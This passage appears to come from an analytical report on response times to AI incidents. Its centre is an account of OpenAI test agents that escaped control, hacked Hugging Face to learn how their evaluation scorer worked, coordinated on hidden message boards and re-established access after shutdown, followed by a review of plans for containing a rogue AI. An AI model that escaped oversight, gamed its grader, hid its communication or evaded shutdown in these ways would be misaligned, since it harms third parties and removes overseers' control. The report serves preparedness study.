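Detection took far longer than any other step. OpenAI needed 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped, one more to link them to the attack on Hugging Face, and three more to shut down the family of models most involved. Hugging Face had ended that attack six days before OpenAI's alert, so even a shutdown within an hour of the alert would have come too late to help.

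OpenAI could have acted much earlier. The team that saw the message board in May did not get the news to leadership, so the leaders who handled the July outage repaired the damaged service without realising that agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet understand the wider implications when it restarted the tests. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, so if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover what they had done.

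The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Hugging Face's response was quicker but still took about two days, over a weekend. Within 13 hours of taking control of part of one server, the agents had high-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

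Part of the attack also ended by itself. METR found that many agents, including all the main coordinators it could identify, stopped running around the start of 12 July, but METR does not know why. The number of agents did not double at a steady rate either. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, which is over five doublings, but reaching 1,200 took about five more days, which is fewer than five further doublings. The formula is therefore most useful early on, before whatever is spreading starts to run out of places to spread.

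### What outsiders learned, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which one. For the next five days, other companies could look for similar attacks but had no reason to ask OpenAI about them. By 29 July, according to Fortune (2026), the public had a 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI. Fuller accounts appeared only on 26 August. Even then, Forlini (2026) found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

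METR's investigation filled some of the gaps. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but it set the dates under review and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded, and most of the public evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This differs from OpenAI's account of the alert on 19 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, which summarises OpenAI's first statement, also says that each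 company detected the activity separately. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's alert revealed suspicious activity on its own systems and the exchange with Hugging Face revealed where else the agents had been.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesman called its effort to understand such behaviour "extensive and transparent" and said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From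 OpenAI*. Details of the other cases would be valuable to emergency planners because they would show how long detection usually takes, whereas one famous incident shows only that it can take 11 days.

### Why there was time in July

The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Their aim was also narrow. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, because many had received impossible tasks. They took some private data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

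A system trying to escape permanently could have used those 11 days very differently. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident is weak evidence about how much time a hostile system would leave for a response. It is stronger evidence about how people respond to warning signs, because staff at a leading developer saw them for weeks and did not connect them.

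The incident might also have been fairly easy to prevent. METR thinks the filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

### Responders who need AI themselves

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, and then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Its staff gave the records to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

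METR ran into similar filters, but OpenAI removed them on request. A hospital under attack is unlikely to get the same help at short notice. Governments could arrange in advance for vetted responders to use commercial models without these filters, as long as criminals could not easily pose as responders.

Even a willing AI model may be a poor investigator. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for its investigation, although the model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the researchers overlooked for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

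Reading all 1,300 transcripts by hand would have been impractical. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the units of text a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word). Even if each transcript had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years.

A second AI supplier helps if the usual model is unavailable, but helps less if both models share a fault. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. An exercise could cheaply test how much responders depend on their usual model by forbidding them to use it and recording which tasks stop.

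### Attacks that happen again and again

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

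But good practice is not universal. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count alone does not show how many.

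If each breach occupied a team of investigators for five days, 52 breaches a day would keep 260 teams busy, whereas the spring rate would have needed about 33 at most. Surge capacity can meet this kind of demand, because the work is familiar and outside specialists can do much of it. Japan would still do better to prevent most of the breaches, since getting organisations to install updates is easier than recruiting 227 more teams.

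A response is also more useful when an attack is repeated. One victim may have only minutes to respond, but the next has until the attackers reach it. Suppose criminals use the same method against 50 new companies a day. If the authorities publish a warning and a remedy after one day, 50 companies will already have been attacked, compared with 200 after four days. Later companies benefit only if they can apply the remedy, and the long backlog of software repairs shows that many cannot do so quickly.

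### Pandemics and published models

An AI model's part in a pandemic might end when somebody releases the pathogen. Switching off the model could prevent a second attack but would not help people already infected. After the release, health officials would face much the same work as in a natural outbreak, and they would probably have days or weeks to respond.

If infections double every four days, an outbreak grows 32-fold when officials take 20 days to detect it and act, but eightfold when they take 12. An attacker who infected people in eight cities at once would start three doublings, or 12 days, ahead of an outbreak in one city, which would more than cancel out the eight days saved by the faster response. Better disease surveillance would help against both kinds of outbreak, so it is one of the safer purchases for a government that doubts AI will ever cause a pandemic.

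The deadline for preventing the spread of model weights is their publication, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The harm may come months later, though, and people can use that time to repair software, screen orders for dangerous materials or watch for attacks, but only if somebody quickly discovers what the model can do. Publication also helps defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows.

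OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If so, the most useful time to respond may be between a leading developer's first test of a dangerous capability and the release of a comparable open model. Governments can use that time only if the developer shares its test results.

### A system that resists containment

Loss of control is the hardest case for preparedness, because the system itself may work against the response. RAND has looked at what governments could do if such a system spread around the world. In 2025 its researcher Vermeer, whose work Gruetzemacher summarises, considered three drastic options:

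- Shutting down the internet. Vermeer found a complete global shutdown particularly difficult.
- Using other AI systems as weapons. One kind would hunt the rogue system, and another, "digital vermin", would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing power. Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively.
- Setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse. This could disable electronics over a wide area, including electronics that people need to stay alive.

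None of these looks dependable. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunting system would probably need as much freedom as its target, so responders might end up with two systems they could not control. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency also struggled to find out which machines to shut down and who could do it.

Gruetzemacher's response plan, published in May 2026, is the most detailed reply to this pessimism. It separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all, and plans a response only to the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends making changes beforehand so that people could regain control, for example by fitting power stations with physical switches that no software can override. The proposal draws on work by Vermeer and a RAND colleague, Heitzenrater, on defences that rest on physical and mathematical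 limits, which even a superintelligent system could not get round. Such a system might still deceive the people who operate the switches.

The response has two stages, containment and neutralisation. Containment removes the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the system needs to operate. If AI systems have accidentally set off a runaway chain reaction, as trading programs can in a market crash, automatic circuit breakers disconnect them from each other. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that it worked.

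The measures come in three classes. Class 0 measures are local, such as isolating a system within one data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, on a large scale, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

Circuit breakers save time because nobody has to make a decision. Suppose harm doubles every six hours, and detecting it takes 10 hours, deciding what to do takes eight and acting takes six. The harm grows 16-fold over those 24 hours. Without the decision, the response takes 16 hours and the harm grows about sixfold. Gruetzemacher also wants the breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers themselves fail, which partly answers the objection that a rogue system could disable its own off switch. However, an attacker could then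 cut off a hospital by damaging a breaker.

Before using Class 2 measures, Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, since using them on a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, but concedes that nobody may be able to reach it quickly. The system would keep spreading while officials checked. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility of shutting infrastructure down by default if operators cannot reach anyone in charge. That would be dangerous, because a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut communications and trigger the shutdown.

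The second stage, neutralisation, removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions, because a hidden copy could otherwise start again. The July incident was a small example of this problem. OpenAI's repairs after the outage wiped the message board, but the company had not dealt with the agents' tendency to build one, and a new board appeared the day after the tests resumed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained high-level access to an OpenAI system using material that earlier agents had left behind. On 29 July, six days after OpenAI staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, the company found another version and shut that down too.

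OpenAI had two advantages in this clean-up: it owned the computers and had built the models. A government pursuing a system across several countries would have neither. Gruetzemacher's plan is most convincing for accidents and for deliberate escapes that responders catch while the system still depends on a few known data centres. Against a system that has already spread widely, the plan mainly offers advance preparations that make the system less likely to succeed, such as reserves of food and medicine that would let leaders risk a shutdown. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences might also deter such a system from trying. That may be true, but nobody can test it safely on a system capable of succeeding.

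### Harms with no starting point

The timing formula works only if the harm begins at a definite moment, and some harms don't. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" for a process in which organisations come to depend on AI over many years, staff lose the skills to work without it, and supervision gradually becomes a formality. No alarm would sound, because almost nothing would change on any given day. By the time people noticed, a circuit breaker would be little use, since switching off the AI would also stop services that nobody could run without it.

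Signposts like those of the Californian water agency can replace an alarm. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a few hours each year, under safe conditions, to estimate how long it could treat patients without them. If the estimate fell from ten days to four, managers could retrain staff or restore a manual procedure while some staff still remembered how it worked.
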